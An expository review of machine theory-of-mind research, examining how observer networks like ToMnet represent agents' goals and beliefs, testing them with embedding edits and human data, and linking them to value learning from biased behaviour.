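Researchers can record every number inside a trained observer and overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with an infant. They can therefore look for a represented goal directly, but "finding a goal" in a network can mean several things. Suppose ToMnet has observed an agent that prefers the pink object. The goal is *decodable* if a person or a simple program can tell from the character embedding that the agent prefers pink. It is *used* if the prediction net relies on that information, so that scrambling it spoils the predictions. It is *causally correct* if replacing pink with blue in the embedding, and leaving everything else alone, gives the right predictions for an otherwise identical agent that prefers blue:

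$$\hat{\pi}(a\mid x,\ e_{\text{pink}\to\text{blue}})\approx P(a\mid x,\ \text{same agent, preferring blue})\quad\text{for every board }x$$

A decodable goal need not be used, because an embedding could record the favourite colour without affecting the prediction net's output. A goal can also be used without being causally correct, as when an edited embedding leads to sensible predictions on open boards but nonsense near walls. Of these properties, only causal correctness comes close to goal attribution, and only if the test includes boards that the generator never makes.

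### Agents sorted by favourite colour

In the experiment where ToMnet received single snapshots of planning agents, its character embedding had only two numbers, so Rabinowitz and colleagues could plot it. They plotted 100 agents and coloured each point by the agent's true favourite object. Unobserved agents lay in the centre, and observed agents with the same favourite lay together. The plot still showed the agents' favourites when the researchers trained ToMnet to predict only the next action, so the pattern didn't depend on the goal information in the consumption target.

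The pattern is what one would expect from an observer that infers goals. If nearly every agent seeks one of four colours, the log probability of colour $k$ after several snapshots is

$$\log P(k\mid h)=\log P(k)+\sum_j\log P(a_j\mid x_j,k)+\text{constant}$$

where $a_j$ is the move in snapshot $j$ and $x_j$ is the board. Each snapshot adds its own term, and the character net also works by adding one vector per snapshot. The embedding could therefore hold a compressed version of this sum.

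But a crude tally of the colours an agent has stepped towards is also a sum, and it would sort the agents in much the same way. Any observer that predicts these agents well must give pink-seekers and blue-seekers different embeddings. The past episodes reach the prediction net only through the embedding, so two agents with the same embedding would get the same predictions on the same board. ToMnet's accuracy already implied that its embedding contained each agent's favourite colour in some form, and the plot shows that this form is simple enough to see.

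### What the information penalty separated

The neural-network agents were harder to summarise. A two-dimensional embedding was too small for good predictions, and the researchers found little structure in an eight-dimensional one. They attribute the lack of structure to the deep prediction net, which can decode a disorganised embedding, and to the fact that nothing in training encouraged an organised one.

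The information penalty supplied that pressure. Each dimension of the embedding is then a Gaussian, and one with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ costs

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

A dimension that stays at $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=1$ adds no penalty and carries no information about the agent. Rabinowitz and colleagues gradually raised the penalty's weight, $\beta$, from 0 to 0.01. At $\beta=0.01$, distinguishing four equally common favourites adds at least $0.01\times\ln 4$, or about 0.014, to the loss. In the experiments without a penalty, past episodes had reduced the consumption loss alone by about 0.2, so storing the favourite would lower the prediction loss by much more than it added in penalty.

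The penalized network used four of its eight dimensions. Two separated blind agents, sighted agents without memory and sighted agents with memory. The other two separated agents by favourite colour. For blind agents, the colour dimensions stayed at their uninformative default.

That last detail helps to show that the colour dimensions record the colour an agent's behaviour favours. A blind agent can't steer towards its favourite colour, so its behaviour doesn't reveal which one that is. The detail fits both accounts, because an observer that attributed goals couldn't tell which colour a blind agent prefers, and one that merely noted where agents end up would find no consistent colour.

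In a population of agents with different fields of view, separate dimensions of ToMnet's embedding also reflected the two traits, two for how far an agent could see and three for its favourite colour. The four colours formed a rough tetrahedron, the only arrangement in which four points are all equally far apart. The same tetrahedron appeared for each sighted group, whatever its field of view.

ToMnet stores an agent's favourite colour separately from its eyesight. This is the most goal-like thing anyone has found in the network, because the colour preference could in principle be combined with any kind of agent. But the training data favoured this separation, because the two traits were unrelated in the generated agents. The penalty compares the embedding with a Gaussian whose dimensions are independent, so storing unrelated facts in separate dimensions tends to reduce it. An observer could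 learn to separate the traits without learning to predict the behaviour of an agent with a combination it had never encountered.

#### Left-handed and right-handed agents

The penalized network also divided the sighted agents without memory into two clusters that the researchers hadn't known about. To find out how the clusters differed, they set the character embedding to the centre of each cluster in turn and read off the predicted moves from many squares of a board. ToMnet predicted anticlockwise exploration for one cluster and clockwise exploration for the other. The agents had learned to keep following either the wall on their left or the wall on their right, which are two classic ways of exploring a maze without memory.

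This is a real discovery about the agents that nobody had labelled in advance. The evidence also goes beyond decoding, because the researchers changed the embedding and the predictions changed in an interpretable way. However, they changed a habit of movement. An observer that modelled behaviour without attributing goals would also learn a preference for following the left wall. Rabinowitz and colleagues do not report the matching test for favourite colours, which would move an embedding from pink to blue while keeping the agent's style of exploration fixed.

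### Shuffling the embeddings

To measure how much ToMnet's predictions depend on each embedding, the researchers shuffled embeddings among the agents in a batch, so that the network predicted one agent's behaviour from another's embedding. The table gives the losses on new agents.

| Embeddings | Next action | Objects consumed | Squares occupied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
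| Character embeddings shuffled | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |
| Mental-state embeddings shuffled | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both shuffled | 2.02 | 0.77 | 3.31 |

Shuffling the character embeddings raised the consumption loss from 0.14 to 0.78. An observer trained without a character net had a loss of only 0.30, so having another agent's embedding was worse than having none. An observer trained without past episodes learns to spread probability across the colours, whereas one given another agent's embedding confidently predicts the wrong colour. Shuffling also made the action predictions slightly worse than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 1.61.

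ToMnet clearly uses the character embedding. But shuffling embeddings between agents would also worsen the predictions of an observer that followed the rule "the same colour as last time", because it would receive a different agent's last colour. Shuffling whole embeddings is much like swapping the agents' past episodes, which one could do without looking inside the network.

The size of the increase is also hard to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, warns that in activation patching, where an internal state is copied from one run of a network into another, the copied state may be incompatible with its new context. A shuffled mental-state embedding describes a different maze with the objects in different places. A shuffled character embedding might describe a blind agent when the current episode shows a sighted one. Some of the extra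 loss may come from such contradictions, which never occur in training, rather than from removing useful information.

Shuffling the embeddings only among agents of the same species would remove some of these contradictions. One could also check whether ToMnet then predicts a sensible route to the donor's favourite colour. The average loss doesn't show this because it only measures how badly ToMnet predicts the original agent.

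### Building the goal into the network

One can design an observer to represent an agent's goal instead of searching for such a representation after training. In *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind*, Oguntola, Hughes and Sycara (2021) divide an observer into a belief model, a desire model and an action model. They point out that if all three are neural networks trained together, nothing ensures that the desire model's output represents an intention. ToMnet's "mental-state" net has the same problem.

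Two of the models were therefore written by hand. The belief model keeps a map of what a person has seen, in which old observations gradually become less certain. The action model is A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm. Only the desire model is a neural network, and its output is the place that the person intends to reach. If that place is changed, A\* recalculates the route, so the goal has the correct causal effect on the route to the extent that the hand-written planner is correct.

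The observer predicted people's movements in a simulated rescue mission in the video game Minecraft. Oguntola and colleagues made its desire model easier to interpret with concept whitening, which lines up individual dimensions of a network with labelled concepts. The ten concepts included whether a critically injured victim was in view, how much time had passed, and what the player had been told about the mission. The observer identified the next victim or room in 84.0 per cent of cases with the concepts, compared with 73.0 per cent without them.

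This result depended heavily on the choice of concepts. Accuracy fell to 69.2 per cent without the concepts for what players had been told, and to 41.2 per cent when the researchers also removed those for elapsed time. There were only 75 recordings, a fifth of them used for testing, so all these figures are rather uncertain.

A simple decision tree using only the concept dimensions correctly identified, in 93.0 per cent of cases, whether the observer had predicted a critical victim, another victim or an opening. This doesn't show that a concept caused the prediction. "Critical victim in view" would be active before many trips to critical victims even if the desire model relied on something else in the scene. Oguntola and colleagues left it to future work to change a concept and observe what happens to the inferred intention.

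### An observer that predicts through beliefs and desires

In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind*, Doering and colleagues made changes of this kind to an observer of simulated pedestrians. The 24 destinations on their map fall into six categories, such as places to study, eat or exercise. For each trip, the simulator picks a category according to the pedestrian's preferences, then a place in that category that the pedestrian believes is open. Every place is actually open, so any belief that one is closed is false.

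The observer receives ten earlier trips by the same walker, five recent trips, and the current path so far. It processes them in three steps.

1. A desire head uses the earlier trips to estimate how strongly the walker prefers each of the 24 places.
2. A belief head compares the earlier trips with the recent ones and estimates, for each place, the probability that the walker believes it to be open. If someone used to visit a café often and has stopped, they may believe it has closed.
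3. A goal head predicts the destination. It receives the estimated desires and beliefs and a summary of the current path, but has no direct access to the earlier trips.

The simulator supplies true labels for all three outputs during training but not during testing. Doering and colleagues trained the observer on 2,040 trips by 15 walkers, with eight patterns of belief.

Their most useful control has the same three encoders and is trained on the same labels, but its goal head takes the raw embeddings of the trips as input instead of the estimated desires and beliefs. Comparing it with their model shows the effect of restricting the goal head to those estimates. The table gives the percentage of destinations that each observer predicted correctly, including Doering and colleagues' inverse planner, which correctly assumes near-shortest routes.

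| Test | Restricted observer | Control | Inverse planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar walkers and beliefs, half the path | 36.3 | 31.5 | 34.8 |
| New walkers, familiar beliefs, half the path | 36.1 | 27.5 | 40.4 |
| Familiar walkers, held-out beliefs, half the path | 34.4 | 28.5 | 34.0 |
| New walkers, held-out beliefs, half the path | 38.0 | 28.8 | 39.8 |
| New walkers, held-out beliefs, whole path | 55.9 | 44.9 | 94.2 |

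On these figures, forcing predictions through desires and beliefs improves accuracy, even for patterns of belief that were absent from training. But the advantage over the control isn't reliable. When Doering and colleagues later trained both networks five times with the same default losses, the control did better on familiar walkers, with 25.3 per cent against 19.6 per cent. In worlds where walkers had many more false beliefs, the two were about equal. The researchers therefore claim only that the restricted observer remains competitive while giving people something they can edit.

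#### Good predictions with hardly any use of beliefs

The observer's stable accuracy on held-out beliefs looks like evidence that it can reason about new false beliefs. One of the two held-out patterns combines closures that had occurred separately in training. The other is a stricter test because two of its five closed places were never closed in training, so the belief head had only been trained to answer "open" for them.

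However, Doering and colleagues also trained a version without the belief head, and its accuracy on familiar patterns of belief stayed within one percentage point of the complete observer's. Removing the desire head reduced accuracy much more. They suggest that beliefs rarely affect where a walker goes because it believes at most five of the 24 places are closed. That is reasonable, but if so, a steady score on new patterns of belief mainly shows that an observer can predict these walkers fairly well without knowing their beliefs. Doering and colleagues don't report how the version without the belief head performs on new patterns, which would be the more relevant comparison.

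The belief head was also not very accurate. It classified 76.1 per cent of individual places correctly, while answering "open" every time would have been correct for about 86 per cent. This comparison is a little unfair because the training deliberately gave extra weight to closed places. The F1 score for closed places is a better measure. It combines the share of reported closures that are correct with the share of true closures that the head finds. The head scored 0.39 on the test trips, compared with 0.24 for answering "closed" every time, so it had learned something about beliefs, but not much.

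In the worlds with many more false beliefs, the F1 score rose to 0.52, but closures were also more common and so easier to guess. Answering "closed" everywhere would score 0.46 in these worlds, so the belief head's lead over this trivial rule is smaller than before. The rise is therefore weak evidence for Doering and colleagues' explanation that a shortage of closed places had limited the belief head's performance.

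The researchers also tried ToMnet's shuffling test on the belief estimates. Giving the goal head another walker's beliefs hardly changed its predictions, with an average KL divergence of about 0.002. Setting all beliefs to "open" had a larger but still small effect (0.024). The goal head therefore responds somewhat to the belief input, but its predictions barely depend on whose beliefs it receives.

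### Replacing a desire

To test causal correctness, Doering and colleagues overwrote the estimated desires with a standard set for a different category. For example, if a walker seemed to want a class, they substituted the desires for food. They left the beliefs and the observed half of the path unchanged and ran the goal head again.

When the researchers spread the new desires evenly over the four places in the target category, the total predicted probability of those places rose by 0.34 on average. When they instead used the average of the network's own estimates for walkers with that desire, it rose by about 0.15. The effect was statistically significant for at least 27 of the 30 pairs of categories in each version of the test, and it was about as large for new walkers.

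The effect is strong but too small to be causally correct. A walker who wants only food will go only to places that serve food, so the probability of the food places should rise to 1. Before the change, the five categories other than the walker's real one had a total probability of at most 1, so they averaged at most 0.2 each. The correct average rise is therefore at least 0.8, more than twice what the observer predicted.

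The goal head's training inputs could explain the shortfall. During training, it received the current path and the desire head's estimates, which were sometimes wrong, but never the true desires. It therefore did best by relying only partly on the estimates. When a researcher then enters a new desire as a fact, the goal head gives it the same partial weight. Training the goal head partly on true desires would test this explanation.

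The intervention also can't show whether the observer represents desires or habits. In this simulator, a walker's preferences and its record of visits are nearly the same, except where a false belief keeps it away from somewhere. An observer whose "desire" numbers were just smoothed visit counts would make much the same predictions after an edit as one that represented desires.

### Closing the destination

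Doering and colleagues edited beliefs in a similar way. For trips to one of the walker's three favourite places, they changed the belief estimates to mark the true destination as closed and the other places in its category as open. Halfway along the path, the predicted probability of the true destination fell by 0.015 for familiar walkers and 0.024 for new ones.

The effect for new walkers remains statistically significant when each walker counts only once. For familiar walkers, it becomes borderline (p = 0.052). But in the simulator, walkers never set out for a place they believe is closed, so the correct probability of doing so is zero.

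How much of the required fall the observer achieved depends on the probability it started from. A second experiment gives a lower limit for that starting probability in the worlds with many false beliefs. After the edit, the observer's average probability for the simulator's new destination was 0.087 lower than its average for the old destination before the edit. Probabilities can't be negative, so the old destination must have started at an average of at least 0.087. The edit lowered it by only 0.011, at most about an eighth of the way to zero. In the ordinary worlds, the same experiment found that marking the destination as closed very slightly raised its probability.

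We would expect this result if the goal head had learned to give little weight to unreliable beliefs. It also shows why a statistically significant change in the right direction is a weak test of causal correctness. The belief estimates can affect the prediction without influencing it the way a belief influences a walker's actions.

#### Asking the simulator what the walker would do

In the second experiment, Doering and colleagues checked the edited predictions against behaviour. They made the same change in the simulator as in the observer and had the simulator select a new destination for the walker. They then compared this destination with the one to which the edited observer gave the highest probability.

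| Worlds | Edit | Same destination | Simulator's destination in the observer's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few false beliefs | Desire | 9.0–9.5% | 33.4–36.0% |
| Few false beliefs | Belief | 8.2–8.9% | 35.1–37.2% |
| Many false beliefs | Desire | 18.1–21.5% | 43.3–47.2% |
| Many false beliefs | Belief | 6.4–7.7% | 34.7–36.8% |

The ranges cover familiar and new walkers. Random guessing among the 24 places would be right 4 per cent of the time, and five guesses would include the right place 21 per cent of the time. The top-five results were also significantly better than those obtained when the researchers randomly reassigned the simulator's destinations.

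No observer could score 100 per cent in the first column of figures, because the simulator chooses partly at random within a category. But after a change of desire, the category is known. An observer that accepted the edit and picked any of the category's four places would be right 25 per cent of the time, and its top five could always include the right place, since it has room for all four. The actual observer did worse on both measures.

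Part of the problem is that the observer predicts destinations poorly even without editing. When the simulator produced a complete new walk to the changed destination and the unedited observer saw the first half, the observer named the destination in only 10 to 18 per cent of cases. The researchers describe their results as controlled "counterfactual consistency" and don't claim that the observer can predict behaviour under changed mental states in general.

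### What the labels settle

If a dimension of ToMnet's embedding separates pink-seekers from blue-seekers, people have to decide what to call it. Training on true mental states removes that uncertainty. Here, the belief head was trained to match the simulator's record of beliefs, and its accuracy can be measured on new walkers. Success shows that the walkers' behaviour contains information about their beliefs and that a network can learn to extract it. It doesn't show that a network would represent beliefs without being trained to, which was the more interesting possibility raised by ToMnet's false-belief tests.

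The labels also don't determine how the belief head computes its output. Preferences never change in this simulator, so if a walker stops visiting a favourite café, the cause is either chance or a belief that the café is closed. The belief head can therefore learn to infer a false belief from a lapsed habit. If a person stopped going because they were tired of the coffee, the belief head would still tend to predict that they think the café is closed, because its training contained no other lasting reason to stay away. It could make this mistake and still score perfectly on the simulator's labels.

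The labels also do not make the goal head use beliefs properly. Doering and colleagues assume a causal model in which desires and beliefs together determine the destination, and they give the network the same structure. They say that editing the goal head's inputs therefore gives the right kind of counterfactual "by construction". This is true of the simulator's equations, but the goal head is trained and can combine its inputs in any way that lowers the loss. Its weak response to a closed destination shows that it did not learn the simulator's rule.

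### Editing an observer that had no labels

The same methods could test an observer like ToMnet, which isn't given labels for the goals of the agents it observes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a good model, although it studies an agent's own plans rather than an observer's predictions. The researchers trained probes, which are small decoders, to read the agent's plans from its internal activity. Adding the directions found by the probes to that activity made the agent plan and follow a long route when a shorter one was available. Directions from untrained probes of similar size worked much less often, so the change wasn't just caused by disturbing the network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when language models read false-belief stories, their representations of a character's beliefs appear to influence their answers,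 but are sensitive to changes in wording that shouldn't matter.

The version of ToMnet with the information penalty is the natural place to start, because it already stores species and favourite colour in separate dimensions. Researchers could leave pink-seekers with memory out of its training, then combine the species dimensions from a blue-seeker with memory and the colour dimensions from a pink-seeker without memory. The resulting embedding would describe a kind of agent that ToMnet had never observed. If the colour dimensions represent a goal, ToMnet's predictions from this embedding should match the behaviour of real pink-seekers with memory, and random changes of the same size to the embedding should work less well.

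A network could pass this test even if the stored colour only made it predict movement towards pink. The researchers would therefore also need boards with a barrier that the generator never builds, such as a one-way door, and would need to train the network on how the door works without using coloured objects. On these boards, changing the stored colour from pink to blue should change both where the network predicts the agent will end up and the route it takes, including whether it goes through the door.

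## Tests on people and on agents the generator did not make

An observer trained only on artificial agents is of limited use if it can't predict people. The direct test is to train an observer on generated agents, freeze its weights, and compare its accuracy on new generated agents with its accuracy on people or on agents that someone else built. Few studies have run this test. Rabinowitz and colleagues used no human data and left comparing ToMnet's inferences with human ones for future work. Oguntola and colleagues predicted people's movements in Minecraft, but they also trained on recordings of people.

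Mao and colleagues ran what looks like a direct test, using ToMnet+, an extension of ToMnet that predicts which of several acquaintances an agent will walk to on a gridworld, and so whom the agent prefers. They tested it on 30 virtual agents and on human participants. They take the human results as confirmation that ToMnet+ can infer simple social networks.

However, no network was trained on virtual agents and then tested on people. Each participant had a separate network, trained on that participant's own games. The game also deducted one point per step and showed participants how many points each friend was worth, as calculated from a questionnaire they had filled in. Participants therefore had an explicit reward function and a fixed penalty for walking, much like ToMnet's planners, and the network only had to infer scores that the participants could see on the screen.

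### People acting out ten scripts

Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*. They wrote ten small programs for agents in a ten-by-ten gridworld with coloured blocks. Some agents patrol, for instance by walking left until they hit a wall and then right until they hit another. Others use A\* to pursue a goal, such as fetching a green block and carrying it towards an empty corner. Each program produced 100 recordings of 50 steps. The researchers trained a neural network modelled on ToMnet on 900 of the 1,000 recordings to predict which of six actions an agent would take next, and kept the other 100 for testing.

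Ten people then acted out all ten scripts, for 30 steps each, without seeing the code. Jha and colleagues mention no retraining for this test, so the network had probably learned only from the scripted agents. They plot its accuracy but don't give the figures, so the exact drop is unknown. They report that their method, ROTE, was significantly more accurate than the network on both the people and the scripted agents.

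ROTE doesn't train on the scripted agents at all. It asks a language model to write about 30 Python programs that might explain an agent's first 20 steps, and then weights the programs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\lambda\mid h)\propto P(\lambda)\prod_i P(a_i\mid o_i,\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a program, $o_i$ is what the agent observed at step $i$, and $a_i$ is what it did. The prior $P(\lambda)$ is the probability that the language model gave to the program's text. ROTE assigns a probability of $1-\epsilon$ to the action that a program predicts and divides $\epsilon$ equally among the other five actions. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and two programs have the same prior, one that gets all 20 steps right becomes $(0.9/0.02)^2$, or about 2,000, times as probable as one that gets 18 right. ROTE then runs the most probable programs forward and combines their predictions.

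The table gives the percentage of correct predictions over roughly the next ten actions. Each row uses the language model that did best with that method on the scripted agents.

| Method | Scripted agents | People acting out the scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Language model writes programs (ROTE) | 52.2 | 32.9 |
| Language model names the actions directly | 34.0 | 17.1 |
| Language model proposes goals and beliefs, followed by inverse planning | 20.2 | 15.6 |
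| Guessing among six actions | 16.7 | 16.7 |

ROTE lost more than a third of its accuracy on people. It had trained on neither population, so the drop can't be a failure to transfer from the generator. The people probably followed the scripts loosely, made slips, or understood them differently from the programmers. Any trained observer would face the same difficulty, so a drop in its accuracy on people wouldn't all be due to its training. A method like ROTE could help show how much of the drop comes from people being harder to predict.

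The test was also easy in one respect, because the people pursued the generator's goals rather than their own, and every routine they acted out was in the network's training data. Their behavior could differ from that data only in how they carried out a plan.

#### What the comparison says about learned observers

ROTE's advantage over the network is weak evidence against training on generated agents in general. The network had only ten agents to learn from, whereas ToMnet had 1,000 per species in its simplest experiment. It also received only the current recording, not the past episodes that ToMnet's character net uses. ROTE's language model had learned from a vast amount of code, which Jha and colleagues say is rich in gridworlds and programs for agents.

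This prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because ROTE also did much better than the same language model did when it predicted directly instead of writing programs. Direct prediction was right 31.0 per cent of the time on scripted agents and 15.1 per cent on people. The inverse-planning row deserves less weight because that method scored exactly zero with both other language models, which suggests that it often failed to produce usable answers.

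One advantage of programs here is that a short rule such as "turn round at the wall" applies to any board. Jha and colleagues let ROTE watch a scripted agent for 20 steps in one environment and then predict the same agent's next ten actions in another, using the programs it already had. ROTE was less accurate than in the original environment but more accurate than the other methods.

ROTE's other advantage is that its hypotheses aren't limited to a fixed list of agents. Unlike the ideal observer of ToMnet's random agents, it can recognise an agent that alternates between left and right if the language model writes a program that alternates. But it can't consider programs that the language model doesn't write. In one example from Jha and colleagues, the language model described a patrolling agent as exploring at random.

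A program may contain a goal, as when it searches for a route to a green block, or only a rule about movement. Jha and colleagues also asked 25 people to predict the human players' moves. ROTE was more accurate than these people on some repetitive routines, such as walking up and down, but clearly less accurate on goal-directed tasks, such as moving blocks to a corner, where attributing a goal would help most.

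Jha and colleagues would reply that much of human behaviour follows routines. When someone steps onto a crosswalk, we can predict that they will cross without knowing where they are going. An observer can therefore predict people well in many situations from regularities alone. But when something interrupts the routine, such as a closed road, the next move depends on where the person wanted to go.

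### Unfamiliar partners in Overcooked

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination*, the Overcooked study whose observer learns from labelled intentions, tests cooperation with partners that the system has not encountered before, all of them generated policies rather than people. The researchers trained ten policies for the training pool and another ten for the test, using the same learning algorithm and giving each policy random extra rewards so that their behaviour would differ. This test is stricter than ToMCAT's, where the "unknown" teammates followed policies from the training data, but the new partners still come from the same generator.

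The system groups the policies in its pool by how well they play together. If two pairs of cooks each earn 200 points, and average 150 when they exchange partners, their similarity is $150/200=0.75$. The researchers train one specialist to cooperate with each group. They also train one observer per group to predict its members' intentions, and a general observer for all groups. When the system is paired with a new partner, it finds the group observer whose predictions are closest to the general observer's and uses that group's specialist.

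This method matched or beat a single cooperator trained with the entire pool in six of seven kitchen layouts when the whole kitchen was in view, and in all seven when the view was restricted. So an observer's predictions can help a system choose how to cooperate with a new individual.

However, the observer didn't need to predict intentions for this to work. The standard version predicted 44 intentions, such as picking up an onion from a particular pile. When the researchers had it predict the six basic actions instead, the average score was only slightly lower. Recognising a partner's style of play was apparently enough to choose a specialist, whether or not the observer represented what the partner wanted.

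### More agents or more kinds of agent

The same study offers some evidence on whether a larger population helps. In the hardest kitchen, the researchers varied the training pool from 5 to 75 policies and tested with 25 new ones. Larger pools improved both their method and the single cooperator, but improved their method more. However, every policy came from the same training procedure, so the experiment varied how many policies there were but not how many kinds.

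Their toy communication game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends one of four letters, and Bob has to guess the number. After each round Bob learns the right answer, so he can work out Alice's code. If every Alice uses a different letter for each number, there are 24 possible codes. A pool of five Alices covers at most five of them, while a large pool may cover all 24, in which case a new Alice will always use a familiar code. An Alice who shifts her code by one letter every round is a different kind of agent, and Bob would never encounter her by training only with fixed-code Alices, however many there were.

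Adding individuals to the training pool also doesn't help unless training makes use of them. In this game, a single Bob trained with the whole pool had more trouble adapting as the pool grew, and the researchers think it learned a compromise that suited no Alice especially well.

There is less evidence about adding kinds of agent to the training set. ToMnet learned to predict both species of random agent when it trained on both, but Rabinowitz and colleagues tested it on the same two species. IRENE did best on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark when it trained on all four background tasks, but these tasks differ more in their situations than in how the agents behave. Neither result shows whether training on more kinds of agent helps an observer predict a kind it was not trained on.

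By Ortega and colleagues' bound, an ideal observer's total extra loss on any one of ten equally common policies is at most 2.3, and with a thousand such policies the limit rises only to 6.9. There is no such limit for a policy left out of the generator. This is a good argument for a broad generator, but a real network has limited capacity, and the compromising Bob shows that it may handle a broad population badly.

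A useful experiment would train several observers on the same number of agents and recordings, but give each observer two, four, eight or sixteen kinds of agent. Every observer would then predict the behavior of a kind of agent that none had trained on, and then of people. If accuracy rose with the number of kinds, the variety of agents would be helping, since the amount of data was the same.

### Why prediction errors matter for value learning

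Rabinowitz and colleagues expected models like ToMnet to be important for value alignment, which means getting machines to pursue what people actually want. In one approach, value learning, a machine infers people's values from their behaviour and then acts on those values. This is difficult mainly because people have biases. Rabinowitz and colleagues recognised that an observer may need to allow for an agent's systematic biases, but none of the agents they generated had characteristically human ones.

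Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after losing a lot of sleep. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A machine that assumed the student had planned well might infer that they like losing sleep and missing deadlines. If it assumed the wrong bias, an excessive taste for immediate pleasure, it might infer that they enjoy writing at night and delete the draft so that they could enjoy writing it again.

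Their simulated agents are a simpler case. One agent sets off for a large reward but gives in to temptation when it passes a smaller one. Another has the same values but foresees the temptation, so it takes a longer and more dangerous route around the smaller reward. An observer trained only on generated agents that plan well would tend to infer that the first agent likes the smaller reward best and that the second wants to avoid it. A helper relying on these inferences might bring the smaller reward to the first agent and remove it for the second, though both want the larger one.

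### Learning the bias instead of assuming it

Shah and colleagues tried to learn such biases from behaviour. To model how the demonstrator (the agent being observed) plans, they used a value iteration network, a neural network whose structure imitates value iteration. The network takes a map and a reward function as input and outputs the demonstrator's probable actions. One can fix the rewards and train the network to learn how the demonstrator plans, or fix the network and adjust the rewards until its output matches the demonstrator's behaviour.

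Behaviour alone can't separate a planner from its rewards, so the researchers tried two methods, each with an extra assumption. In the first, they assumed that they knew the demonstrator's rewards in 7,000 gridworlds, trained the planner on those, and then used it to infer the rewards in another 1,000. In the second, they assumed that the demonstrator was close to optimal. They first trained the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations.

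The demonstrators were an optimal agent and five biased ones: the two that differ in how they handle temptation, one that looks only a few steps ahead, one that is overconfident about where its moves will take it, and one that is underconfident. Each also had a noisy version that usually, but not always, chose better actions over worse ones. Shah and colleagues scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward an optimal planner would earn by pursuing it, as a percentage of the maximum. The first two columns of figures below are averages calculated from their results for individual demonstrators.

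| Method | Six demonstrators without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learned planner, assumed near-optimal at first | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Network planner, assumed optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network planner, assumed noisily rational | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Exact planner, assumed near-optimal | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

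On average, learning how the demonstrator plans worked better than either fixed assumption with the same type of network. But for demonstrators without noise, it did almost no better than assuming they were optimal. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming optimality does well because a biased demonstrator often still reaches the best square, and knowing that square is enough to earn nearly the maximum reward.

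They conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner "dwarfed" the benefit of learning the bias. This is true without noise, where the exact planner scored about nine points higher even though it didn't model any of the five biases. But with noise, it did far worse than the learned planners. An exact planner that allowed for noise would be a fairer comparison, but the results don't include one, so the overall result is less clear than they conclude.

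The method with known rewards did better on noisy demonstrators, possibly because an agent that always takes the best action reveals only which action it prefers, while a noisy agent's mistakes also reveal how strongly it prefers it. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives a related example, in which a rational person moves away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, which reveals the preference. An observer can use this only if it knows how optimists plan.

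#### Good predictions from useless rewards

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planner and the rewards together without either extra assumption. An optimal planner pursuing the inferred rewards earned only 2.6 per cent of the maximum, but this version predicted behaviour better than the others that used a network. In new gridworlds with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the optimal demonstrator's actions. The version that started from an optimal planner predicted 63.6 per cent, although an optimal planner pursuing its inferred rewards earned 88.5 per cent of the maximum for this demonstrator.

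The planner and the rewards had probably adapted to each other, for example by using low numbers for attractive squares. Any other planner that tried to maximise those numbers would go to the wrong places.

This matters for ToMnet, whose prediction net is also trained jointly with the embeddings it takes as input. An observer could use an embedding to predict an agent's route around new walls, which is much of what goal attribution requires, without representing the goal in a form that a helper could pursue. Testing on new layouts is therefore not enough for value learning. The test must also give the inferred goal to an independent planner and check that the planner does what the agent wanted.

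#### Limits of the experiment

Shah and colleagues stress that they used simple simulated problems instead of real people because only a simulation gave them plenty of data and true rewards to compare with. They also assumed that a demonstrator has the same bias in every task, which they call a very strong assumption, since people probably plan differently in different areas of life. The method would also be hard to apply to people because the planner learned each demonstrator's bias from scratch using thousands of examples, far more than anyone could collect from one person with known goals.

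### Training on many artificial planners

Shah and colleagues suggest extending their work by using meta-learning to acquire a prior over planners, and perhaps ToMnets to infer beliefs. They don't work the idea out, but in one possible version, a generator would make thousands of artificial agents that differ in both what they want and how they plan. An observer network would learn to predict each agent's rewards from a few episodes, with the simulation supplying the true rewards as labels. It would then infer a person's biases and values together from a small amount of their behaviour.

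The case for this proposal is that it would solve the data problem, because the observer would learn about biases in general before observing a particular person. The generator also wouldn't need to include an exact copy of each person. For instance, if its agents varied in how strongly they discounted the future, a person whose discounting fell within that range would not be substantially new to the observer.

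*Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) raises a doubt about ToMnet's approach of learning theory of mind from synthetic agents. It argues that an observer probably needs built-in structure about rational action, and cites work in which standard neural networks failed to distinguish appearance from reality. This is a reason for caution but not a decisive one, because when the generated agents are planners, the training data already contains a lot of structure about rational action, even though none is built into the network.

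A more serious objection is that the person who writes the generator must decide which habits are biases and which are values. Suppose someone always takes a long way round to avoid a small risk. One programmer might build such agents to overestimate the danger, and another might build them to dislike danger more. If the agents behave identically, observers trained on the two generators will make the same predictions. But a helper guided by the first observer would take the short route on the person's behalf, while one guided by the second would not. If one generator produced both kinds of agent, the observer's odds for each explanation would just be those the programmer had chosen.

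Researchers can get around this in some cases by testing people whose rewards they know. A game like the one used with ToMnet+, where players see what each target is worth, would be suitable. Researchers could train an observer on generated planners with many different biases, then have it infer the targets' values from people's moves without seeing those values. Unlike the existing tests on people, this would measure whether value inference carries over from artificial agents by comparing the inferred values with the known ones. Even a good result would apply only to the biases people show while playing for points, which may differ from those that lead a student to miss a deadline.
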